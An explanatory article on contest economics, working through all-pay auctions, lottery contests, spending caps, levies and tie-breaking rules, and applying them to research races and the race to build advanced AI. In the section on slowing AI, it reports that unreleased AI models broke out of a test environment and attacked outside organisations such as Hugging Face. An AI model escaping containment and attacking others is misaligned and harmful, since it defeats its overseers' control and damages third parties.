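# Effort caps, taxes and entry fees as tools for limiting contest spending

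## Contests and the ways to limit what is spent in them

A contest is a competition in which every participant pays for its effort, win or lose. When companies race for the same patent, for example, each pays for its own laboratories, and the company that comes second gets none of the money back. Lobbying for a government contract and campaigning for office have the same structure. Effort means whatever counts towards winning, such as a bid, an advertising budget or months of research. Because the losers get nothing for their effort, the rivals' combined spending can use up much of the prize's value, and legislators and regulators have often looked for ways to limit it. Economists study these measures mostly with two simple models, the all-pay auction and the lottery contest, which differ in how much luck affects the outcome and sometimes imply opposite policies.

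### Two models of a contest

In an all-pay auction, the contestant who makes the most effort is certain to win, and everyone pays, including the losers. Che and Gale use this model in *Caps on Political Lobbying* to describe two lobbyists who want the same government contract from a politician. The law forbids her to sell the contract openly, so she gives it to whichever lobbyist has spent more, and the loser does not get their contribution back.

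Contestants may differ in their valuations (what winning is worth to each of them) and in their ability. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, point out that the two differences are equivalent: a contestant who values the prize at 100 but pays 2 for each unit of effort behaves exactly like one who values it at 50 and pays 1. A single number can therefore represent both differences, and the "stronger" contestant can be the one who values the prize more or the one whose effort costs less.

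In a lottery contest, which goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying, a contestant's chance of winning is their share of total effort. Each unit of effort works like a ticket in a draw, so a contestant who supplies 30 of 40 units has a three in four chance of winning. An election campaign is a natural example, since advertising more improves a candidate's odds but doesn't guarantee a win.

*A nested contest* (Amegashie, 2012) illustrates the difference between an all-pay auction and a lottery contest with two judges. The first observes every contestant's effort perfectly and picks the highest, which makes the contest an all-pay auction. The second observes effort through noise, or has a leaning that the contestants cannot see, which makes it a lottery contest under suitable assumptions about the noise or the leaning. Between the two is a family of models in which each effort is raised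 to some power before it counts. As that power grows, luck matters less, and in the limit the model becomes the all-pay auction.

The choice of model depends on how reliably the bigger spender wins, which is often hard to know in advance. Subject matter alone does not settle the choice. Baye and his co-authors list political campaigns, research races and lobbying among the uses of the all-pay auction.

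### Why contestants in an all-pay auction must randomise

Take two contestants who value the prize at 100 and 50. Each unit of effort costs one, and each contestant knows the other's valuation.

No pair of fixed efforts is stable, because at least one contestant could always do better by changing its effort. Suppose the stronger contestant settles on an effort of 30 and the weaker one knows it. The weaker contestant would put in slightly more than 30 to win a prize it values at 50. The stronger would then do better to go slightly higher, and the efforts would keep rising. They wouldn't settle at a tie, since slightly more effort would turn a coin toss into a certain win. Once the stronger contestant's effort reaches 50, the weaker one gives up and puts in nothing, because going higher would lose it money even if it won. The stronger contestant is then wasting nearly all of its 50, so it cuts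 back to almost zero, and the weaker contestant comes back in.

What does survive is a pair of probability distributions. Each contestant draws its effort at random, in such a way that neither could do better by changing its own behaviour (game theorists call this a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium). With valuations of 100 and 50 the distributions are simple:

- The stronger contestant picks an effort between 0 and 50, every value being equally likely.
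- The weaker contestant stays out half the time, and otherwise picks from the same range in the same way.

The stronger contestant's effort therefore averages 25 and the weaker's 12.5, for a total of 37.5. The stronger contestant wins 75% of the time, because it always wins when its rival stays out and wins half the time when its rival competes.

Neither contestant has a reason to change its strategy. If the weaker contestant puts in 20, it wins 40% of the time, which is worth 20 to it, so it breaks even. If it puts in 40, it wins 80% of the time and again breaks even. The stronger contestant wins 70% of the time with an effort of 20 and 90% of the time with an effort of 40, and comes out 50 ahead in both cases. The randomness reflects the fact that a rival who can predict an opponent's spending can beat that opponent cheaply, and lobbyists need not literally choose their spending by chance.

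Che and Gale give the general results for a contest in which the stronger contestant values the prize at v1 and the weaker values it at v2. The stronger contestant's expected effort is v2/2, the weaker's is (v2/v1)(v2/2), and the total is v2(v1+v2)/(2v1). The stronger contestant wins with probability 1 − v2/(2v1).

Total spending is lower when one contestant values the prize more than the other. If both contestants valued the prize at 50, they would spend 50 between them on average, the entire value of the prize. If the stronger contestant's valuation rises to 100, the total falls to 37.5, and at 200 it falls to 31.25. The stronger contestant's average effort stays at 25 in all three cases. The whole drop comes from the weaker contestant, which stays out three quarters of the time when its rival's valuation is 200. A limit that makes unequal rivals more equal can therefore raise total spending,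 as Che and Gale found for certain caps.

In this model, adding another underdog does not raise expected spending and may lower it a little. A third contestant who valued the prize at 40 would put in nothing, because only the two strongest contestants compete when all the valuations differ, an earlier result that Baye and colleagues confirm. If the third contestant instead valued the prize at 50, the same as the weaker of the original two, there would be infinitely many equilibria, with expected totals from about 36.2 to 37.5. The total is highest when one of the two weaker contestants stays out altogether.

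### The same rivals in a lottery contest

In a lottery contest, a little more effort always raises the chance of winning a little, and there is no threshold at which a tiny increase turns a loss into a win. The contestants can therefore settle on fixed efforts. The formulas in Amegashie give 22.2 for the stronger contestant and 11.1 for the weaker, for a total of 33.3. In general, the total is v1v2/(v1+v2). The stronger contestant supplies two thirds of the effort and so wins two thirds of the time.

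Each contestant adds effort until one more unit would return exactly what it costs. At that point, an extra unit raises the stronger contestant's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 1 because that contestant values the prize at 100. The same unit raises the weaker contestant's chance by about two points, because the rival exerts more effort. This gain is also worth 1, since the weaker contestant values the prize at 50.

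| With no limit, valuations 100 and 50 | All-pay auction | Lottery contest |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger contestant's expected effort | 25 | 22.2 |
| Weaker contestant's expected effort | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Total | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| Stronger contestant's chance of winning | 75% | 66.7% |
| Stronger contestant's expected net gain | 50 | 44.4 |
| Weaker contestant's expected net gain | 0 | 5.6 |

The all-pay auction, where the highest effort always wins, produces more total spending here than the lottery contest, but only because the rivals are fairly close. Once the weaker valuation falls below about 41% of the stronger one, the ranking reverses, because luck keeps a weak contestant competing in the lottery contest, while near-certain defeat drives it out of the all-pay auction. Amegashie works through a case with valuations of 25 and 4, where total spending is 2.3 in the all-pay auction and 3.4 in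 the lottery contest.

Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that a cap, which can raise spending in an all-pay auction, does not do so in a lottery contest. Anyone choosing a tool to limit spending therefore needs some idea of how far effort decides the outcome. The numbers in the table also rest on the assumptions that rivals know each other's valuations, choose at the same moment, and care only about average gains and losses. Real contests often break these assumptions.

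### Four tools, and two things to measure

A cap limits how much effort a contestant may put in. A rigid cap is one that nobody can exceed. A flexible cap lets contestants go over the limit if they accept a penalty or use a less efficient route. When Che and Gale wrote, US election law had something close to a rigid cap on paper, with a limit of $1,000 on what an individual could give a candidate. In practice, a donor at the limit could still help by giving to the candidate's party.

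A levy, or tax on each unit of effort, makes effort more expensive but leaves contestants free to choose how much to exert. Whoever collects the levy may return the revenue to the contestants under a stated rule, as a rebate. A subsidy makes effort less expensive, but it can still reduce total effort if it widens the gap between rivals. If a subsidy paid half of the stronger contestant's costs in the all-pay auction above, that contestant would behave as though it valued the prize at 200, the weaker one would stay out more often, and total effort would fall from 37.5 to 31.25.

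An entry fee is a fixed charge for taking part. It doesn't change the cost of each additional unit of effort, so it works mainly by changing who enters. An organiser can also auction entry rights, selling a fixed number of places to the highest bidders before the contest starts. With either tool, a contestant will pay at most what it expects to gain from competing. That amount can depend heavily on the contest model. In the bottom rows of the table, a weaker contestant who is sure to face the stronger one would pay up to 5.6 to enter the lottery contest but nothing to enter the all-pay auction.

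Judging these tools requires separating effort from outlay, which is everything a contestant pays, including taxes, penalties and fees. The two are equal in the 100/50 example only because each unit of effort costs 1 and there are no other charges. Suppose a government now adds a levy of 1 per unit of effort in the all-pay auction. Each unit then costs 2, so the contestants behave as though they valued the prize at 50 and 25, and total effort halves to 18.75. Total outlay stays at 37.5, half of which now goes to the government. The levy therefore halves the problem if the complaint was that lobbyists flood the legislature with advertising, but it does nothing if the complaint was that lobbying costs companies too much, unless the government returns the money in a way that leaves effort unchanged. Whether either complaint justifies intervening depends on what the effort produces.

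### The race to build advanced AI

Economists have begun to model competition between AI companies as a contest, because a few firms spend heavily before anyone knows who will lead, and much of the reward may go to the leader. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up forecasts for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, with over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. Those totals cover everything the four companies build, so they are only a rough guide to spending on the race itself. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs compete for a commercial prize, and an earlier arrival date improves a lab's odds, much as extra effort does in a lottery contest. AI competition differs from a lobbying contest in at least three ways. AI companies earn revenue during the race and keep their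 data centres if they lose, whereas a losing lobbyist gets nothing for the money spent. They also compete repeatedly and can react to each other. Gan leaves out revenue during the race and has each lab choose its pace once, while *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms earn profits as they go and stop when they see a rival stop. The largest difference is probably the shared danger. A rival lobbyist can only take the prize, but in both of these models a rival's progress can also cause a disaster that wipes out everyone's payoff. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is high enough, each firm would rather stop, provided the other does too. Some of the spending also has aims other than taking the lead. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so a limit on total spending could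 reduce safety work too.

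## Deciding whether less spending is wanted

Before choosing between a cap and a levy, a regulator has to decide what the limit is for. The aim could be to waste less money, reduce the activity itself, slow its pace, make it less dangerous, or improve the chance that the right contestant wins, and these aims can conflict.

In the earlier all-pay auction between rivals who value the prize at 100 and 50, the stronger contestant wins 75% of the time. On average, the prize is worth 87.5 to the winner, and the two contestants spend 37.5 between them. A regulator who replaced the contest with a coin toss would save the 37.5, but the weaker contestant would win half the time, and the prize's average value to the winner would fall to 75. If the spending produces nothing useful, the coin toss is still better, because the contest leaves only 50 after subtracting the spending. If outsiders get full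 value from the spending, the contest is better by 12.5.

Other aims conflict too. A levy of 1 per unit of effort halved effort in the same auction but saved the contestants nothing. A limit on total spending could slow an AI race but make it more dangerous if firms responded by cutting safety work.

### A test for the next unit of effort

Suppose a unit of effort costs 1, brings outsiders a benefit b and does them harm h. Cutting that unit saves 1 and avoids h but loses b, so the cut helps when 1 + h exceeds b. The test leaves out the prize because somebody wins it either way. Any new value that effort creates counts in b, whoever receives it. Both b and h refer to the next unit of effort, and they may differ considerably once a limit has removed the least useful spending.

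In pure lobbying, b and h are both zero. The hours that lobbyists put into winning a contract produce nothing for anyone else, so each unit cut saves 1, provided the effort uses up real resources. A cash contribution, as in Che and Gale's example, moves money from the lobbyist to the politician, so b equals 1. Cutting the contribution helps only if it does some harm, such as producing a worse law.

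Ordinary research is different because other people use the results. If $1 million of research produces gains of $2 million across the economy, b is 2, and cutting the research saves $1 million but loses $2 million in gains.

For a dangerous technology, whether to cut spending can depend on a very small probability. Suppose $1 million of research on a virus again produces $2 million of gains, but adds a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would cost $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 million, so h is 5 and cutting the research helps. If the chance is one in ten million, h is 0.5, and the research should go ahead. Nobody can measure probabilities that small with much confidence, so reasonable people could easily disagree about which case applies.

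### Duplication and spillovers in research races

In theory, research races can involve too much effort or too little. Effort can be excessive because rivals who chase the same discovery duplicate each other's work, and because part of the winner's gain is business that the loser would otherwise have had (economists call this business stealing). It can be too low because other firms learn from an inventor's patents, products and former employees, usually without paying (knowledge spillovers).

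Glenn Loury's 1979 patent-race model focuses on wasteful spending. Each firm makes a single investment, which buys it a certain chance per year of making the discovery, and the first firm to succeed takes the discovery's whole value. When a firm invests more, the discovery tends to come sooner, which benefits society. But the firm also counts as a gain its better chance of beating its rival, which has no benefit for society.

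Suppose two equal firms each have a 10% chance of success per year, and everyone discounts the future at 5% a year. A firm's return on its last dollar is proportional to the discount rate plus its rival's chance of success, or 15%, while society's is proportional to the discount rate alone, or 5%. Each firm invests until its last dollar earns it a dollar. That dollar returns 33 cents to society, so b in the test is a third and cutting effort helps. Loury found that firms in such a race invest more than is best for society, and that free entry can bring in too many of them.

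His model assumes that the winner collects the discovery's full value. In the example above, if society gained more than three times what the winner did, the last dollar invested would return more than a dollar to society, and the firms would be investing too little.

Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz found in 1980 that an industry can spend too much on research in total while its costs fall by less than they should. This can happen when competing firms each pay for research to lower the cost of making the same product, because they repeat one another's work. Capping each firm's research in such an industry would save money, but it would also hold back progress that is already too slow.

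Data are needed to tell which force is larger. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, could separate the two because firms with similar technology often sell different products. For each US firm in their data, they distinguished research by firms with similar technology, which should help it, from research by firms competing for its customers, which should hurt it. A simple correlation could mislead, since firms in a promising new field may all spend more and do better. Bloom and his colleagues therefore relied on changes in federal and state tax incentives, which altered the price of research for reasons unrelated to a field's promise.

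Spillovers were the larger effect, and the gross social returns to research were at least twice the private returns. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of marginal social to private returns had risen from 3 to 4. If a firm stops investing when its last dollar just pays for itself, these ratios imply that b is roughly between 2 and 4, well above the cost of the research. This is a good reason to subsidise ordinary research, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to limit it.

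The estimates are averages across many firms, so a particular race could still be wasteful. They also provide little evidence about rare disasters that haven't happened yet. Bloom and colleagues found lower social returns at smaller firms, which tend to work in technological niches, so a limit that mainly restrained small firms would probably forgo less social benefit.

### When effort changes the prize

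So far the prize has had a fixed value, but effort can make it larger or smaller. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, give the example of lobbyists who contribute to a candidate before an election. Each contribution makes the candidate more likely to win office and be able to return the favour, so it raises the rival lobbyist's potential gain. In a war, an attacker reduces the prize by destroying part of the territory it hopes to take.

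Their model of war is an all-pay auction in which the two sides know each other's costs. Suppose the territory is worth 100, a unit of effort costs either side 1, and each unit of the attacker's effort also destroys 1 of the territory's value. Their formulas then imply an average effort of 19.3 for the attacker and 30.7 for the defender, or 50 in total. If attacks did no damage, the two sides would spend 100 between them. The damage halves their spending because a ruined territory is less worth fighting over. But it also destroys 19.3 of the territory's value, so the total loss is 69.3, and a regulator who looked only at spending would miss more than a quarter of it. The attacker also wins less than a third of the time, even though effort costs both sides the same.

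Damage to the prize can even help a contestant with higher costs. In another of Betto and Thomas's examples, one contestant has higher costs than its rival at every relevant level of effort and still does better. Its extra cost of moving from medium to high effort is lower than the rival's, and high efforts damage the prize most for the rival. Reducing an underdog's costs can therefore leave it worse off.

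A catastrophe in an AI race would be an extreme form of this damage, because it would also harm people who never entered the contest.

### Growth against extinction risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies how large the danger from AI would have to be before society should give up the benefits. He considers a single decision-maker who acts for everyone, so there is no race. While advanced AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity has a probability δ of dying out each year. Continuing is worthwhile as long as δ × v is no greater than g, where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption.

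Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is typically valued at $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person. If growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year, one more year of AI brings a 10% gain and an expected loss of 6%, so society should continue. If the risk is 2%, the loss rises to 12% and society should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, so they are useful only for showing how sharply the answer depends on the risk.

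As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. With a 1% risk, society should stop running the AI when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, γ, which describes how fast extra consumption loses its value to people. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%.

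Jones then considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone immediately or works from then on. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk that would be worth accepting.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
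| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, moving from fast growth to infinite consumption barely raises the acceptable risk, but halving the death rate raises it greatly, because a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe. The strongest argument for developing AI quickly is therefore probably medical.

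The same reasoning gives a rough test of whether delay is worthwhile. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, waiting a year raises each person's chance of dying that year by half a percentage point. Leaving consumption aside, the wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than that. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, and they should be willing to wait for a smaller reduction. His model doesn't include delay or safety research, though he acknowledges that both could lower the risk.

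Jones (2025) later took up safety spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* The paper starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. In about a third of the simulations, the best level was zero because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. The b-and-h test can thus give opposite answers for safety research and for work that makes AI more powerful, but a limit on total AI spending would reduce both.

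Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the economic gains from AI will come slowly, because the tasks machines can't yet do, which he calls weak links, hold back the rest. But weak links may bring the dangers forward, since someone who misuses AI needs to break only one, such as the financial system. If clinical trials and factories are the bottleneck, a year's pause in frontier research might delay new cures by much less than a year, so less would be lost by pausing.

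A summary from the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance describes simulations by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which explosive growth may arrive, but with a 75-year delay. According to the summary, humanity may have time to deal with the risks. That follows only if the dangers take as long to arrive as the benefits, and Jones's own argument about weak links is a reason to doubt that they will.

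### The public dispute over slowing AI

By 2026, employees of AI companies were among those asking for ways to slow AI down. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, by Fist and Khan, reports that more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed an open letter about automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. The signatories want the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of this development.

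The best argument for pacing is that safeguards take time to develop, and faster AI research may not speed them up enough. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants enough time to improve safeguards and let independent evaluators check them.

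Some evidence already supports this concern. Fist and Khan describe how unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They also warn that AI might help someone design a virus before others can develop defences. If they are right, h depends on speed, and the same research would do less harm if it came later.

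Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, take these risks seriously but still call slowing AI a "drastic step", because AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. In a follow-up, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They worry especially that governments would do it badly. A ban on data centres, for example, would slow risky research and useful applications alike.

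Fist and Khan would prefer to prepare for a narrower intervention. If automated research became seriously dangerous, the government would identify the riskiest activities and encourage companies to move people and computing power into safety work and wider use of existing AI. This would reduce effort with a high h while keeping much of the effort with a high b, which makes it more attractive than a general slowdown if regulators can tell the two apart. Fist and Khan acknowledge that they haven't settled which activities to restrict.

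The US government has refused to slow AI development. President Trump's main argument, as Kumari reports it, is that the country must not lose its lead over China, because "whoever wins AI wins". That argument is about who gets the prize and whether a rival would slow down too, so someone could accept it and still think a slower race would be better for everyone.

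## Setting a firm cap between two unequal rivals

A regulator who thinks rivals spend too much could forbid each of them to spend more than a fixed amount. Che and Gale showed that in an all-pay auction between unequal rivals, such a rigid cap can lower total spending, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on its level. Spending can rise because a cap on both contestants takes away the stronger one's main advantage, its ability to outspend its rival whenever it chooses. The weaker contestant then competes more often, and its extra spending can exceed what the stronger one saves.

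In the earlier example, with valuations of 100 and 50, the contestants spend an average total of 37.5 without a cap. A cap of 50 or more makes no difference, because neither contestant would spend more than 50 anyway. If the cap is below 50, the outcome depends on whether it is above or below 25, which is half the weaker contestant's valuation.

### Caps that change the bids but not the total

Suppose the cap is 30 and a coin toss settles any tie. If both contestants always put in 30, the weaker one, which values the prize at 50, would have an even chance of winning and would lose 5 on average. It would rather stay out, and the stronger contestant would then cut back. The contestants therefore still have to randomise how much they put in, as they did without a cap.

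Both contestants can now choose the same effort much of the time, because neither can break a tie at the cap by going above 30. An effort just below the cap is sure to lose to a rival at 30, while slightly more effort would give an even chance of winning. Both contestants therefore avoid efforts just below the cap, which leaves a gap between the cap and some lower effort b′.

The rest follows from the requirement that each contestant does equally well from every effort it uses:

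1. Raising effort from one level to another costs both contestants the same amount, so it must be worth the same to both. The stronger contestant values the prize twice as much, so the increase must add half as much to its chance of winning. This is only possible if the weaker contestant uses each positive level of effort half as often as the stronger one does.
2. The contestants cannot both stay out some of the time, because either could then win cheaply with a tiny effort. The stronger contestant therefore always competes, and the weaker one competes half the time.
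3. Staying out earns the weaker contestant nothing, so its other efforts must also break even. At b′ it wins with probability b′/v2. At the cap m it also wins half of the remaining cases, so its chance is (1 + b′/v2)/2. Breaking even there means that v2 times this chance equals m, which gives b′ = 2m − v2.

With a cap of 30, b′ is 10. The stronger contestant spends 30 with probability 80% and otherwise picks an amount uniformly between 0 and 10. The weaker one stays out with probability 50%, spends 30 with probability 40%, and picks an amount between 0 and 10 with the remaining 10%.

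The contestants' average efforts are still 25 and 12.5, and the stronger one still wins 75% of the time. *Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) explains why the total doesn't change. The contestants lower their efforts above 30 to the cap, but they also raise their efforts between 10 and 30 to it. For the stronger contestant, the first change lowers average effort by 4 and the second raises it by 4.

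The same cancellation happens at any cap between 25 and 50. A regulator who looked only at the largest bids would see them fall and might think the cap was working.

### Caps that make both contestants spend the limit

If the cap is 20, the weaker contestant gains 5 by spending 20 and tying, because a half chance at the prize is worth 25 to it. Spending less would mean certain defeat, and neither contestant can spend more, so both spend exactly 20 every time and each wins half the time. For any cap m below v2/2, total effort is 2m.

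| Cap | Stronger contestant's average effort | Weaker contestant's average effort | Total | Stronger contestant's chance of winning | Stronger contestant's average gain | Weaker contestant's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75% | 50 | 0 |
| 30 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75% | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 30 | 5 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 50% | 35 | 10 |

As the cap rises past 25, the weaker contestant goes from always competing to staying out half the time, and total effort drops from almost 50 to 37.5. At a cap of exactly 25, the weaker contestant is indifferent between tying and staying out, and total effort in equilibrium can be anywhere from 37.5 to 50.

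A cap m raises total effort only if 2m is greater than the uncapped total, v2(v1+v2)/(2v1). This requires m to be greater than v2(v1+v2)/(4v1), which is 18.75 here. Caps between 18.75 and 25 raise total effort, and lower caps reduce it.

A regulator could easily choose a cap in the harmful range by accident. If average efforts are 25 and 12.5, a cap of 20 would lower the stronger contestant's average spending by 5 but raise the weaker one's by 7.5. A regulator who saw those averages might choose that cap, expecting it to restrain the stronger contestant and leave the weaker one unaffected.

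A cap that cuts spending can still leave the contestants worse off as a group. A cap of 15 reduces their total spending by 7.5, but the weaker contestant, who values the prize less, now wins half the time, so the prize's average value to the winner falls from 87.5 to 75. Their combined gain drops from 50 to 45. A cap raises their combined gain only if it is below 12.5. Any cap below 25 helps the weaker contestant and hurts the stronger one, so they would probably disagree about whether to have one.

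If the spending is a cash transfer to a politician, only the winner's valuation matters, so caps below 25 always reduce the overall gain. Che and Gale allow for an exception when a contestant is willing to spend less than winning is worth to the people it represents. For example, consumers lobbying against a company may each leave the work to others, so their group spends too little. Giving that group a better chance of winning could be an improvement even if total spending rises.

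### How large the rise can be

A cap can raise total spending in this contest to at most v2, the weaker contestant's valuation, however highly the stronger contestant values the prize. The politician could raise the same amount by selling the prize in an ordinary open auction, where the stronger bidder would only have to outbid the weaker one. Dividing v2 by the uncapped total shows that a cap can increase spending by a factor of at most 2v1/(v1+v2).

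For equal rivals the factor is 1, so no cap can raise their spending. In the 100/50 example it is 4/3, so a cap can raise the total from 37.5 to 50. Olszewski and Siegel use valuations of 8 and 2, for which the factor is 1.6 and the total can rise from 1.25 to 2. The factor approaches 2 as the rivals become very unequal, because the uncapped total falls towards half the weaker valuation while the highest capped total stays the same.

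The range of harmful caps also widens with inequality. When the stronger contestant's valuation is extremely high, any cap between a quarter and a half of the weaker contestant's valuation raises spending. A regulator unsure how unequal the rivals are could avoid this range by setting the cap below a quarter of that valuation, though that might be stricter than the regulator wants.

Someone who wants more effort can also use this result. Che and Gale point out that a common cap can replace an explicit handicap on the favourite, which may be useful if the rules must treat everyone alike.

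These calculations assume that cost rises in proportion to effort. *The tripartite auction folk theorem* (Levine, Mattozzi and Modica, 2024) extends the analysis of binding caps to more general costs, including fixed entry costs and head starts that let a contestant supply some effort at no cost. The calculations also assume that nobody can exceed the cap. Limits that contestants can break at a cost may have quite different effects.

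### A third contestant

Without a cap, a third contestant who values the prize at 48 would stay out, and total effort would remain 37.5. A cap can bring the third contestant in. If all three put in 15, each has a one in three chance of winning. That chance is worth 16 to the newcomer, who gains 1 by competing, and the other two gain more. Total effort rises to 45, even though the same cap reduced spending when there were only two contestants.

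This example is based on Che and Gale's extension to more bidders. They rank the contestants from highest to lowest valuation and show that if the cap m is between v(k+1)/(k+1) and vk/k, the top k contestants each spend m, for a total of km.

With three contestants, tightening the cap can increase spending even when the looser cap was already reducing it. At a cap of 17, only two contestants compete, because a one in three chance at a prize worth 48 is not worth 17. Together they spend 34. At a cap of 15, the third contestant also competes, and the total rises to 45. With all three competing, spending falls below the uncapped total only if the cap is less than 12.5.

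A regulator therefore needs to know about potential contestants as well as current ones. A fourth contestant who valued the prize at 45 would join at a cap of 11, taking the total to 44. The total never exceeds the second-highest valuation, so extra contestants don't raise the worst-case total, but they make it harder to find a cap that is safely low.

The contestants who compete are not always the ones who value the prize most. With three contestants and a cap of 20, only two will compete. In one equilibrium, the contestant who values the prize at 48 competes while the one who values it at 50 stays out.

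Olszewski and Siegel study contests with many contestants and many prizes, such as college admissions, and find that any binding cap reduces total effort if the cost of each extra unit of effort is constant or falling. In a two-person contest, a small change in the cap can suddenly change one side's behaviour because each side faces a different opponent. These jumps disappear in a large contest, where everyone faces nearly the same competition. But if each extra unit costs more than the last, a cap can raise total effort even in a large contest. A race between three or four companies for one prize is probably closer to Che and Gale's case than to college admissions.

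### How ties are settled

The coin-toss assumption matters because every contest under a low cap ends in a tie. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, analyzed other tie-breaking rules. One of her examples is weightlifting, where officials gave ties to the lighter athlete.

If the stronger contestant wins every tie, any cap below the weaker contestant's valuation reduces total effort. With the usual valuations and a cap of 20, Szech's formulas give a total of 18, compared with 40 when a coin toss breaks ties. The stronger contestant can guarantee a win by spending 20, so the weaker one stays out 80% of the time. The stronger contestant wins 96% of contests, and its average gain rises from 50 without a cap to 80. This rule works well for an organizer who wants to reduce spending and give the prize to the contestant who values it most, but the organizer would have to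 know in advance who that was.

Ties that mildly favour the weaker contestant have the opposite effect. Szech looks for the rule that produces the most effort. In this example, that rule gives the weaker contestant two thirds of ties and caps spending at 33.3. A tie is then worth 33.3 to each contestant, so both spend the cap and neither gains anything. Total spending is 66.7, well above the 50 possible with a coin toss.

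As the rivals become very unequal, the best cap produces up to twice the uncapped total effort if a coin toss breaks ties. Giving every tie to the weaker contestant can produce three times the uncapped total, and the best intermediate rule can produce four times. Hart found in *Allocation Games with Caps* (2016) that setting different caps for the two rivals can also increase effort significantly. Szech notes that this works much like a tie-breaking rule, because the contestant with the higher cap can always beat a rival who has reached the lower one.

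Che and Gale's result holds even if the coin toss is somewhat biased. With a cap of 20, both contestants still spend the full 20 if the stronger one wins between 20% and 60% of ties. Outside that range, one of them would lose money by always tying, and total spending drops from 40 to 30 or less.

### A judge who favours one side

Politicians usually have opinions about the policies that lobbyists want. In Pastine and Pastine (2009), *Politician preferences, law-abiding lobbyists and caps on political contributions*, the politician prefers one lobbyist's policy, so the other lobbyist must contribute more by a fixed margin to win. If the margin is 10 and the cap is 20, the favoured lobbyist can guarantee a win by contributing slightly more than 10, because its rival cannot contribute more than 20. The cap therefore restrains only the rival.

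Pastine and Pastine found that once a cap binds, tightening it always reduces total contributions, however slightly the politician favours one lobbyist. The unfavoured lobbyist gives up more often, so the favoured one can spend less. A cap no larger than the politician's preference ends contributions altogether.

Introducing a cap can still raise spending if the politician mildly favours the weaker lobbyist. In the example, with a margin of 10, the weaker lobbyist will never spend more than 50, so without a cap the stronger one can guarantee a win by spending slightly more than 60. A cap just below 60 prevents this and lets the weaker lobbyist guarantee a win instead. Pastine and Pastine's formulas imply that total contributions jump from 47.5 to 67.5, while the stronger lobbyist's chance of winning falls from 75% to 35%. Tightening the cap further lowers the total, which falls below 47.5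 once the cap is under about 47.

The table applies Szech's and Pastine and Pastine's formulas to valuations of 100 and 50.

| Who has the advantage | Total without a cap | Total with a cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, and a coin toss settles ties | 37.5 | 40 |
| Stronger contestant wins all ties | 37.5 | 18 |
| Weaker contestant wins all ties | 37.5 | 22 |
| Judge favours the stronger contestant by 10 | 28 | 8.5 |
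| Judge favours the weaker contestant by 10 | 47.5 | 11.5 |

A cap of 20 raises spending only when the contest is even-handed. Even a margin of 1 in the weaker contestant's favour would cut the capped total to about 21. This seriously limits Che and Gale's result, since few politicians are exactly indifferent between two policies. Pastine and Pastine assume, however, that the lobbyists know the politician's preference precisely. If they don't, the contest may be closer to a lottery contest, where a cap does not raise spending either. Che and Gale's result seems most relevant when a measurable performance decides the winner and the judge has no favourite.

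Under a tight cap, both contestants spend exactly the limit in Che and Gale's model, but contestants rarely do in Pastine and Pastine's. A lack of contributions at the legal maximum therefore doesn't prove that the cap has no effect.

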